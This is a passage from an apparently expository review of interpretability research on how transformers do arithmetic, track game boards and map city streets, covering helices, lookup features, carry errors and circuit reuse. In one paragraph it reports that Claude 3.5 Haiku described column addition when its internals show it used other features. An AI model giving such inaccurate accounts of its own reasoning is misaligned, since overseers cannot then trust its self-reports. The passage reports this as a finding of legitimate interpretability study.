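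The main test was a form of activation patching. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number, then overwrote the residual stream at that number with the fitted helix for the right one. They measured how much the logit of the right answer rose, averaged over 100 pairs of problems, and took the best layer for each method:

| What they patched in | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|
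| The model's actual activity | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the linear term | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the activity varies most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial of degree nine | 3.09 |

The helix thus has 86% of the effect of the real activity. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing everything at that position. For GPT-J's two-digit additions, the helix is therefore nearly sufficient and nearly necessary as a representation of the number.

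The helix explains other arithmetic less completely. It had almost the full effect when the task was to subtract 23, but it did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation on whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so GPT-J's number representations must contain something the helix leaves out.

Although a sum depends only on the size of the numbers, Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that a model uses circles to protect against imprecision. They found that a straight line fits GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99 almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). But adding numbers by their positions along this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time on totals up to 100, while GPT-J itself is right more than 80% of the time.

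They then traced how GPT-J, which has 28 layers, gets from two helices to an answer. They call the method the *Clock algorithm*, a name from earlier work on small networks trained to do modular addition. It has four steps:

1. The model represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for *a + b*.
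4. The MLP blocks in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn this helix into logits.

Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads account for 84% of the heads' combined effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark classified eleven as carrying the helices for *a* and *b*, five as passing the finished helix to the logits, and four as mixed. For the third step, they patched in helices at the last position. At some layers, patching in the nine values of the *a + b* helix restored the right answer better than patching in the 27 directions of greatest variation. The outputs of MLP blocks 14 to 18 increasingly resembled this helix and affected the answer mostly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the blocks acted more directly on the logits.

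The account also applies to individual neurons. GPT-J could solve 80% of the problems using only 4,587 neurons, about 1% of its total, when the researchers fixed the others at their average. They modelled the input to each of these neurons as a sum of linear terms and waves in *a*, *b* and *a + b*, using only the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced the real inputs with the modelled ones, the neurons kept roughly 75% of their performance, which is a good result for such a restricted formula but leaves the rest unexplained.

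The biggest gap is in the third step. To turn one dial by the angle of another, a network has to compute something like

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

where *a* and *b* stand for the angles. This requires multiplying a quantity from one number by a quantity from the other, but a neuron starts by adding its inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP blocks use identities of this kind, and say that they could not isolate the computation. They have shown that the model builds a helix for the sum and uses it. A lookup table could build the same helix, though, so this is not yet proof that the model rotates anything.

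The evidence is also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, the best of the three models. Helices fit its activity at each number well, but the *a + b* helix has less effect at the last position. The researchers think this model may combine the Clock with other methods.

### Two paths through 36 + 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an analysis of addition in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers. They did not assume a shape, such as a circle, in advance. They trained a substitute for the MLP blocks that consists of *features*, units designed so that few are active at once and each is easier to interpret than a neuron. They then drew an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

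For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku splits into parallel paths. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. A path of intermediate precision helps narrow the range. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

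In the middle of each path are features that work like entries in a lookup table. One of them responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The Transformer Circuits Thread gives a short argument for why the network needs such a step. Suppose that a single feature read both numbers directly and responded to every pair with a sum of 5. Its input would be a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so

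input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

If both inputs on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too, so the feature would respond to a sum of 4 or 6. A feature for a general sum therefore can't be computed directly from the two numbers, and the lookup features supply the missing step. This at least partly explains how a neuron for results ending in 8 could work.

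To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of some features' activity. When they did this to the features for "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit had not changed, and the last digit was the one 9 + 9 would give. But reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, where the same logic would give 92, so the paths are real but the explanation of the exact digits is incomplete. Reversing a feature is also a stronger intervention than switching it off, and may push the network into states it never normally enters.

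In a companion paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers found that the feature for 6 and 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements, in a column of costs that rise by a fixed amount, and in academic citations. One citation gives volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to supply the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected. This is good evidence that the model reuses the feature, because the task doesn't look like arithmetic. However, the researchers began with texts in which the feature was active, so the example can't show how often Haiku adds in some other way.

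When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the column method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers found that it had instead used the same features as before, so its explanation was no help in finding the mechanism.

The Transformer Circuits Thread describes the features as several intermediate heuristics rather than one coherent program. Yet a full table for last digits needs only 100 entries, and it gives the right last digit for numbers of any length. If the size estimate were always within 4 of the true sum, the two paths together would always give the right sum. Under the definition used here, that would be a general algorithm, although not the one that schools teach. Whether the model has such an algorithm depends on how complete the table is and how accurate the estimate is, and one graph can't establish either.

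### What kinds of mistakes to expect

If a model adds with dials, its most common mistake should be to miss by exactly 10, since numbers 10 apart differ only on the period-100 dial. Kantamneni and Tegmark found this pattern in GPT-J, where 45.7% of wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. They attribute the imbalance to a slight general tendency toward smaller answers.

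Other accounts predict the same mistake. In the earlier example of heuristics for 226 − 68, 148 and 168 were among the closest rivals to 158. A model with a size path and a last-digit path would also miss by 10 if its estimate of size were too far off. A model that used column addition and forgot to carry would be too low by 10, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's answers were not significantly more likely to be 10 too low when the last digits required a carry.

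Carrying matters more in long sums. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B, which reads and writes one digit at a time, 10,000 problems that each involved adding three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to anticipate carries from columns that it hasn't yet written. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, which they call the *carry potential*:

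Φ = (sum of the next column)/10 + (sum of the column after that)/100 + …

For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column sums to 14 and the units column to 11. Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and rounding down gives the correct carry, 1. The hypothesis is that the model's estimate of Φ includes random noise, so when Φ is close to a whole number, the model rounds to the wrong carry and its digit is off by one.

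The noise level that best fits the data is a standard deviation of about 0.05. At that level, the model should almost never get the carry wrong when Φ is 1.51. But if the next two columns add up to 9 and 8, Φ is 0.98, and the model should carry a 1 by mistake about 34% of the time. The actual off-by-one errors were concentrated where Φ was close to a whole number, as predicted, and the formula accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate.

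Two other experiments support the idea. In one, Wen and colleagues pushed the final layer's activity along the direction that separates a lower carry from a higher one. Cases near a boundary switched digits after a smaller push than cases far from it. In the other, they read the column sum and the carry with probes and corrected digits that didn't match. Supplying the true carry raised the share of correct digits from about 86% to 96%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. So the model seems to estimate the carry less reliably than the column sum. Most of this evidence comes from the final layer, where the answer is nearly complete. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not traced the circuit that produces the answer.

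The noisy-carry account also shows a limit of the test on GPT-J, which compared sums that need a carry with sums that don't. If noise causes the errors, they should instead cluster where the last digits add up to about 10, whether just below or above.

The account has not worked for multiplication. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 products. For two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the noisy-carry formula predicted error rates less accurately than a constant rate would have. Multiplication combines several partial products, and the carry potential can reach 17, so this failure isn't decisive.

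When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. For example, it might write 6 or 8 in place of 4, but seldom 3 or 5. The wave account could explain this if the period-2 wave stayed intact when waves with longer periods failed. In the leading digits of the largest products, most errors were off by one, as a faulty carry would cause.

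Bolton and colleagues studied only the models' answers, so the explanation in terms of waves remains a guess. The pattern was much weaker in two other Qwen models (about 70% and 68%) and absent in small models from Meta and Google. The Meta and Google models got fewer than 30% of the products right, which may have hidden the pattern. Even so, an error pattern this specific to one model is poor evidence for a mechanism that all language models share.

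### Whether the heuristics are pieces of a helix

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides most earlier work on addition into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp, but the helix and the bag of heuristics could describe the same network at different scales. A neuron that reads from a helix takes a weighted sum of the helix's nine values and activates when the sum passes a threshold. If most of the weight is on the period-10 dial, the neuron will respond to every number with a certain last digit. Nikankin and colleagues would label that a remainder or digit-pattern heuristic.

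A neuron that relies on the period-100 dial would look like a range heuristic. Suppose its input follows a wave that peaks at 65, and the neuron activates only when the wave is above 59% of its peak value. Among numbers below 100, it would respond to those from about 50 to 80. Neither neuron would show any sign of a circle on its own.

Several findings support this reading. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons follow waves with the same four periods as the helix, and that neurons that read one of these periods often raise the logits of answers spaced by that period. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that the outputs of six period-5 neurons in a Llama model add up to a vector that points roughly to the right place on a five-position dial. The Transformer Circuits Thread likewise treats its features as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method.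 This reading could also explain why models lose only part of their accuracy when researchers remove one heuristic, since other neurons would still read the same dials.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit. On the period-100 dial, 165 has the same position as 65 and 265. If a neuron's input came only from this dial, too many of its strongest responses would be to results near 65 and 265 for it to be labelled "result between 150 and 180". It would also need input from the linear term or a longer wave. Anthropic's researchers also found features for numbers that begin with certain digits, such as 9 or 95, which they say Fourier terms can't describe. The neuron that responds to numbers near 17 or 170 looks like another example.

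The two accounts are also hard to compare because the best evidence for each comes from a different model and a different range of numbers. The detailed work on the Clock used GPT-J and numbers below 100, while most of the work on heuristics used Llama3-8B and numbers up to 300. GPT-J's representations change abruptly at 100, so the helix may not extend smoothly to larger numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also point out that the Llama neurons in the heuristics study have patterns unlike those they found in GPT-J, so each account could be right about its own model.

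A fairer comparison would describe the activity of the important neurons in one model, once with waves and once with heuristics, and substitute each description for the real activity on the same problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark's figure of 75% provides the wave half of that comparison. There is no matching figure for the heuristics, because Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons according to their labels but did not rebuild their activity from the labels.

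## Small models whose task is fully known

It is hard to compare explanations of a pretrained model because nobody knows in advance which procedure, if any, it learned from its training text. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small model from scratch on a single task. They then know the correct algorithm and the world that produced the data, such as the rules of a game or the streets of a city, and can check a proposed mechanism against both. They can also change one detail of the training and see whether a different mechanism forms.

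### Delayed generalisation in modular addition

In modular addition, totals start again from zero when they reach a fixed number, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, a task with only 12,769 possible problems. They used 30% of the problems for training and the rest for testing.

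The network soon solved every training problem but did badly on unseen ones, as a model that memorises would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data (*epochs*), its accuracy on the unseen problems rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called *grokking*.

The finished network used the Clock algorithm, with five dials. Its weights also reveal the step that nobody has isolated in GPT-J, the addition of two angles. On one dial, the quantity that the final step read from the MLP block was mostly

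44.6 × cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 × sin(wa) sin(wb)

where *a* and *b* are the two numbers and *w* is the angle between neighbours on that dial. Because the two coefficients are almost equal, this is close to 44.1 × cos(w(a + b)), as the rule for adding angles requires. Removing the waves for the five dials from the logits reduced the network to guessing. Removing everything else cut its prediction error (the *loss*) by 70%.

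Nanda and colleagues then used these five waves to track the network's training. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised its training problems and did not use the waves. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, although its results on unseen problems hardly changed. Those results improved suddenly only after epoch 9,400, as the memorised answers faded.

For thousands of epochs, a behavioural test would have missed a general mechanism that was already forming. But Nanda and colleagues could see it only because they had found the five waves in the finished network. Someone who examined the network at epoch 5,000 wouldn't have known which waves to look for, and the researchers say they can't predict when such a jump will come.

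Of the 512 neurons in the MLP block, 433 mostly followed a single dial. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar neuron in a network that adds modulo 59. If the neuron responds strongly to one number, it also responds strongly to the numbers about four places away. In these networks, then, neurons that look like remainder heuristics are parts of a general procedure.

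### One task, several algorithms

Transformers trained on modular addition can learn algorithms other than the Clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other gave every position the same fixed weight. Both placed the numbers on circles and solved the task, but the network with ordinary attention used the Clock, while the other used a method the researchers call the *Pizza* algorithm.

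On a 12-hour dial, for example, 2 and 3 are at 60° and 90°, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 75°. The midpoint of 1 and 4, which have the same sum, lies in that direction too, though nearer the centre. The sum of 8 and 9 is also 5 on this dial, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 255°. All pairs that add up to 5 have midpoints on this one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line a midpoint is on. This takes addition and absolute values, which an MLP block computes easily, whereas the Clock needs multiplication, which attention can provide.

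The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the dial, because their midpoint is then always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network made up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. It solved 32.8% of problems with one circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all six.

Most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained did not meet their definition of either method. The number vectors formed circles in only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy, and in 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. The criterion was strict, so some of the rest may have been near misses, but in others the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves. Finding a Clock in one network was therefore not a good reason to expect one in the next.

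*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that Clock and Pizza networks share one algorithm at a more abstract level, because both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. The lower-level difference between the networks still matters for predicting mistakes, because only the Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

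### A game board built from local rules

Othello is a harder test, because which moves are legal depends on all the moves before them. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs become the player's. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on lists of random legal moves. Its training data contained neither the board nor the rules, but its top prediction is an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time.

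Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, summarise the evidence that OthelloGPT represents the board. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes, which are small networks themselves, had error rates as low as 1.7%, but simpler linear probes had error rates above 20%. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found that linear probes work if they classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", because the model tracks whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than its colour. These probes were over 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer. When researchers edited the model's activity along the probes' directions, its predicted moves changed, so the model uses this representation of the board.

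A network can encode information without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that even a one-layer Othello network encodes the board, but only deeper networks use this encoding to choose moves.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found that the model works out the board using many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This rule is sometimes wrong because it ignores who owned those discs before, and later layers then correct the error.

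The same report found 610 neurons that almost perfectly detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Such neurons in three of the layers covered 75% of the 1,036 arrangements that matter. The researchers thought the whole procedure was most likely a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out a compact algorithm alongside it.

Singh and colleagues found evidence for part of this account. A short series of yes-or-no questions about the board predicted activity well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. They then switched off the neurons associated with one arrangement of pieces that makes a move legal. Outside the middle of the board, the probability of that move fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different arrangement made the move legal. The neurons therefore do what their rules predict, but the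 move usually remained an option, and Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms contribute.

A comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* gives a reason why the model might not be able to learn anything neater. A human player works out the new board after each move by updating the previous one. If a transformer finishes computing the board state in layer 5, the state from the previous move is also ready only in layer 5, too late for earlier layers to use. A bag of heuristics may therefore be close to the best this architecture allows in one forward pass.

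### A map of Manhattan that looked incoherent

The Manhattan taxi model is the clearest case of researchers drawing opposite conclusions from a model's behaviour and its internals. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through a street network with 4,580 intersections. Each route listed the start, the destination and a series of compass directions, such as "N" or "SW". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

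Almost every turn the models predicted was legal, but Vafa and colleagues argue that this test is too easy. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that are 1,000 rows high. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

They therefore proposed two stricter tests. In the *compression* test, a model sees two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination, and should accept the same continuations for both. In the *distinction* test, the routes differ in where they end or in their destination, and the model should recognize which continuations are valid after one route but not the other. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the models' turns with other legal ones.

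| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid rides, 10% random detours | Valid rides, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

Even the random-walk model failed half of the compression test. When the detours were the turns it assigned the lowest probability, it completed only 51% of rides at the highest detour rate. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by its routes, which had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a much cleaner map. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

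### What the taxi model contained

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas studied the random-walk model in *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026). For each intersection, they computed a direction in the residual stream by averaging the model's activity when the taxi was there and subtracting the overall average. By comparing the model's activity with these directions, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

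To test whether the model used these directions, they "teleported" the taxi. They chose two intersections, each one move from the destination, that required different moves. With the taxi at the first, they subtracted its direction from the activity in one layer and added the direction for the second. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the correct move for the second intersection. It did so in 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections, and never without an edit.

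The model also encodes, mostly accurately, how the streets connect. The researchers inserted the direction for an intersection, gave the model a move, and measured which of 4,516 intersection directions grew most. The correct next intersection came first for 76.6% of streets and was in the top five for 93.3%. A probe tested on intersections left out of its training found the right one 89.2% of the time.

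A separate part of the model's activity, the *goal compass*, encodes the direction of the destination. Removing it cut the share of long rides that reached their destination from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of moves stayed legal.

Although the model has a good map, it still makes illegal moves, and Beckmann and colleagues trace most of these errors to superposition. The 4,516 directions share a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, and 90% of their variation lies in 244 dimensions, so many directions overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, interference can activate other intersections, and the model may choose a move that is legal at one of those but not at the true position. Many of these mix-ups do no harm because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions.

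The signal is weakest late in a ride that is still far from its destination. This situation was rare in training but much more common in the tests. The rides used to draw the map typically had to cover 32 moves, compared with 9 in the training data. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from its destination made up 0.1% of ordinary states and 5.4% of states in rides like those used for the map, but they accounted for 57% of the illegal moves.

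The compression test has the same problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the model's activity correctly identified the shared intersection for both routes. When they kept other pairs of routes fixed and moved only the destination, the score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest, although the model still located the taxi correctly at the end of almost every route. The low scores came from errors later in the ride.

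Two kinds of intervention support this explanation. At the point of failure, removing the interference eliminated between 63% and 90% of the probability of an illegal move, depending on the type of failure. In the detour test, random edits of the same size eliminated at most 9%. The researchers also strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move:

| Test | Without help | With the true position strengthened |
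|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that reached the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The reanalysis shows that the model had learned the streets much better than its routes suggested, and that it failed largely because it lost track of its position. It doesn't show that the model could navigate reliably all along, since the gains depended on the researchers telling the model where it was, and more than a quarter of detour rides still failed even then.

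The two teams also mean different things by having a map. Vafa and colleagues defined success as accepting exactly the valid routes, and the model does fail by that definition. Their mistake was to infer from its bad routes that its internal map was bad. The difference matters for predicting what more training or a different design could achieve, because a model that only needs to track its position better may be much closer to reliable navigation than one that has never learned the streets.

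Results from a narrower model, also trained on random walks, support this. It made fewer illegal moves than the original and handled detours better, although its map scored no better overall. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which introduced the narrower design, had already changed the test rides so that failures at long-range planning would not be mistaken for a faulty map.

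### A transformer that learns to carry

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, October 2026) reported that a small model represents carries when its training data has a space token between digits. The study trained six-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. The model solved 1% of problems when the digits were run together. With the space tokens, three runs reached 89%, 80% and 78%.

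In long multiplication, the carry from the columns on the right is added to each column's total. If the column total is 47 and the carry is 10, the result is 57, so the model should write 7 and carry 5. The model writes each digit right after a space token, so the computation for that digit can take place at the space. The researchers suggest that this is why spaces help, since without them the same position has to both represent one digit and predict the next.

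At these spaces, the model's activity formed a ring on which the angle corresponded to the size of the carry. To test whether the model used this ring, Satariyan and colleagues took pairs of problems that had different carries but nearly always the same column total, and copied the activity at the space from one problem to the other. If the carry in the example changes from 10 to 5, the digit should change from 7 to 2. For the thousands digit, the answer changed as predicted in 46% of cases when they copied the activity after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth.

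This is good evidence that the model computes something that includes the carry, but because the column totals matched, the space might hold the full result (57) rather than the carry alone. For some middle digits, the carry appeared first at a neighbouring space and only later at its own. The researchers haven't identified the attention heads that move the carry, or shown how the model computes it or why spaces help. They trained the version without spaces only once.

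The remaining errors were almost all off by one, as in Wen and colleagues' account of noisy carries in addition. A slightly wrong carry would cause such errors, but the model also arranges digits on a circle, so a slightly wrong angle for the digit itself would cause them too.

### When a general procedure forms

Nanda and colleagues trained their modular addition networks with *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks a network's weights and so favours solutions that need smaller weights. The networks never generalised without weight decay or a similar constraint to discourage memorising. With enough training problems, the delay before generalising disappeared. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the waves to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of a network that by chance start with favourable weights come to dominate during training.

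The architecture influences which procedure forms. When Zhong and colleagues gradually strengthened the attention in their networks, the learned method switched from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched.

Variety in the training data seems to matter most in the taxi models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained with altered street lengths, compared with 99.6% in the one trained on random walks. These figures may understate what the first two models contain, because Vafa and colleagues' trained probes recovered the taxi's position more than 90% of the time in both. But teleporting also worked for far fewer intersections in those two models than in the random-walk model. The random-walk model also had more data, with 91 million routes against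 31 million and 2.9 million, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. A model trained on random games did well on the compression and distinction tests and played almost perfectly after forced detours. A model trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as the detours began. Random games include many positions that good players would avoid, so rules that work only in typical games are less useful. Models trained on random games also seem to rely on local rules, which suggests that a bag of heuristics can be robust in practice.

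### Why large pretrained models may differ

The modular addition network trained only on about 3,800 problems, going through them 40,000 times, whereas a large language model learns arithmetic alongside everything else in its training text. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more and bigger circuits, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work on one small task. Satariyan and colleagues don't think their result contradicts the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found, because the training data of pretrained models never required them to carry digits systematically.

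Results from small models can also mislead, because a small model can still have more capacity than its task needs. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters for one board game, and the researchers who studied its heuristics suspect that this lets it store many separate rules that a model with less spare capacity would have to replace or compress.

The biggest difference between these small models and large language models is what researchers know before they start. Beckmann and colleagues could find the hidden map because they had the real one and could label every state of the model with the taxi's true position. No such labels exist for most abilities of a language model. Small models can still suggest what to look for, as the Clock did for GPT-J, but each suggestion needs its own test in the larger model.

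## One mechanism reused across tasks

A large language model learns many tasks from the same text, so a procedure it learns for one task might also serve others. Such a procedure would be like a *subroutine*, a piece of code that carries out one operation, such as adding two numbers, and that any part of a program can call. A model with subroutines would be more general than a bag of narrow rules, because it could apply an operation learned in one setting to many others. But it would not be a general reasoner unless it could also pick the right operation for an unfamiliar problem.

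Showing that two tasks use the same parts of a model is weaker evidence for a shared subroutine than successfully transferring an intermediate result from one task to the other.

### Two tasks that share a circuit

Early circuit studies each explained a single task, and critics objected that such circuits revealed little about the rest of the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) responded in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* by comparing two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model has to complete a sentence like "Matthew and Robert went out, and Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". In the other, it is given a list of three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to say what colour the pencil is.

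Other researchers had already worked out the circuit for the name task in a smaller GPT-2. Some attention heads detect that "Robert" appears twice. *Inhibition heads* then direct later heads away from the repeated name, and *mover heads* copy the other name. In the colour task, some heads likewise detect the second mention of the pencil, and mover heads copy a colour. The main difference is in the middle of the circuit, where three other heads pass on which object the question is about.

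The two circuits shared 25 of their 32 distinct heads, an overlap of 78%. Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap this much. In the smaller GPT-2, a known circuit for comparing numbers has almost nothing in common with the one for names.

GPT-2 Medium always answered the colour question with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but didn't single out the wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues then intervened on the three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Forcing these four heads to attend to the two wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7%.

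The researchers had to specify which colours were wrong when they changed the heads, which makes this result less impressive. The head that lowers scores acts directly on the answer, so raising accuracy to 78.1% by changing it alone is weak evidence of reuse. The inhibition heads provide better evidence. Changing only those raised accuracy to 81.5% and made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit.

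GPT-2 Medium contained a mechanism that could have helped with colours but didn't receive the right input. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the information about which object the question is about arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use. An evaluator who found these heads and assumed they worked in every task would have overestimated the model.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cautions against assuming either that a mechanism will be reused in a new setting or that it won't. It also notes that its two tasks both end in "yes" or "no", so they may share a mechanism for answering rather than one for weighing evidence. The name and colour tasks have a similar problem, because both end by copying a word from the prompt.

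### One adder for numbers, months, weekdays and hours

Addition allows a stricter test, because the intermediate result is a number that researchers can predict. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and plain additions of numbers up to 100.

The model could answer the question about August in two natural ways. It represents the months on a circle, so it could rotate six places from August to February, as the small networks trained on modular addition do. Or it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. A model that used the first method would never represent 14 as distinct from 2, because they are the same position on a 12-position circle.

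The accuracy scores are evidence for the second method. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered every question about months when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of them when the sum was higher and the answer wrapped into another year. If the model used a dial, the step from December to January would be no harder than any other.

Feucht and colleagues searched for small sets of directions in the model's activity that carry the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer, to see where the model combines the two inputs. They tested each set by replacing the activity along those directions with activity from another prompt. If the directions for the starting month are right, copying the activity along them from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, such swaps worked in over 93% of cases for months,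 weekdays and hours. Just after it, swapping the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, and they could swap the answer instead. The block therefore seems to do much of the combining. The circle of months didn't reappear at the position of the answer until layers 22 to 25.

The researchers then moved results between tasks. They predicted that copying the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months would make the model answer "February", whatever the question was. Such transfers produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for each of the three calendar and clock tasks. For months, they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention.

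In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into a plain addition should produce 14. The model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. It also gave different numbers for sums such as 3 and 15, which both mean March. This is strong evidence that the model computes an ordinary sum before it converts the result to a month.

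The same technique showed that the model often computes the correct sum even when its final answer is wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gets the wrong answer when asked which month is twenty months after October. The answer is June, since 20 + 10 = 30 and 30 − 24 = 6. When the activity from similar questions the model missed was copied into an addition problem, the model produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month, which a test of calendar questions would have recorded simply as a wrong answer.

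### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons in layer 18 whose fixed vectors point largely along the directions that carry the answer. They found 28 for addition, about 0.2% of the neurons in that block. These 28 included all the neurons they found for months and weekdays, and all but one of those for hours. The table shows the model's accuracy when the researchers switched off either the 28 neurons or all the others in the block. For the calendar and clock tasks, it covers only questions that add at most one full cycle, such as 12 months.

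| Task | Normal | 28 neurons off | All others in the block off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this block's contribution. They are not a complete adder, because the rest of the network was still running in both experiments, and the model stayed well above chance with the 28 switched off. Leaving only the 28 on in the block caused errors mostly on sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the search missed some neurons that track a number's rough size.

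Each of the 28 neurons follows one of the dials from the helix account, or a dial with a period of 20 or 50. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off only those two moved probability from the correct month to the months next to it.

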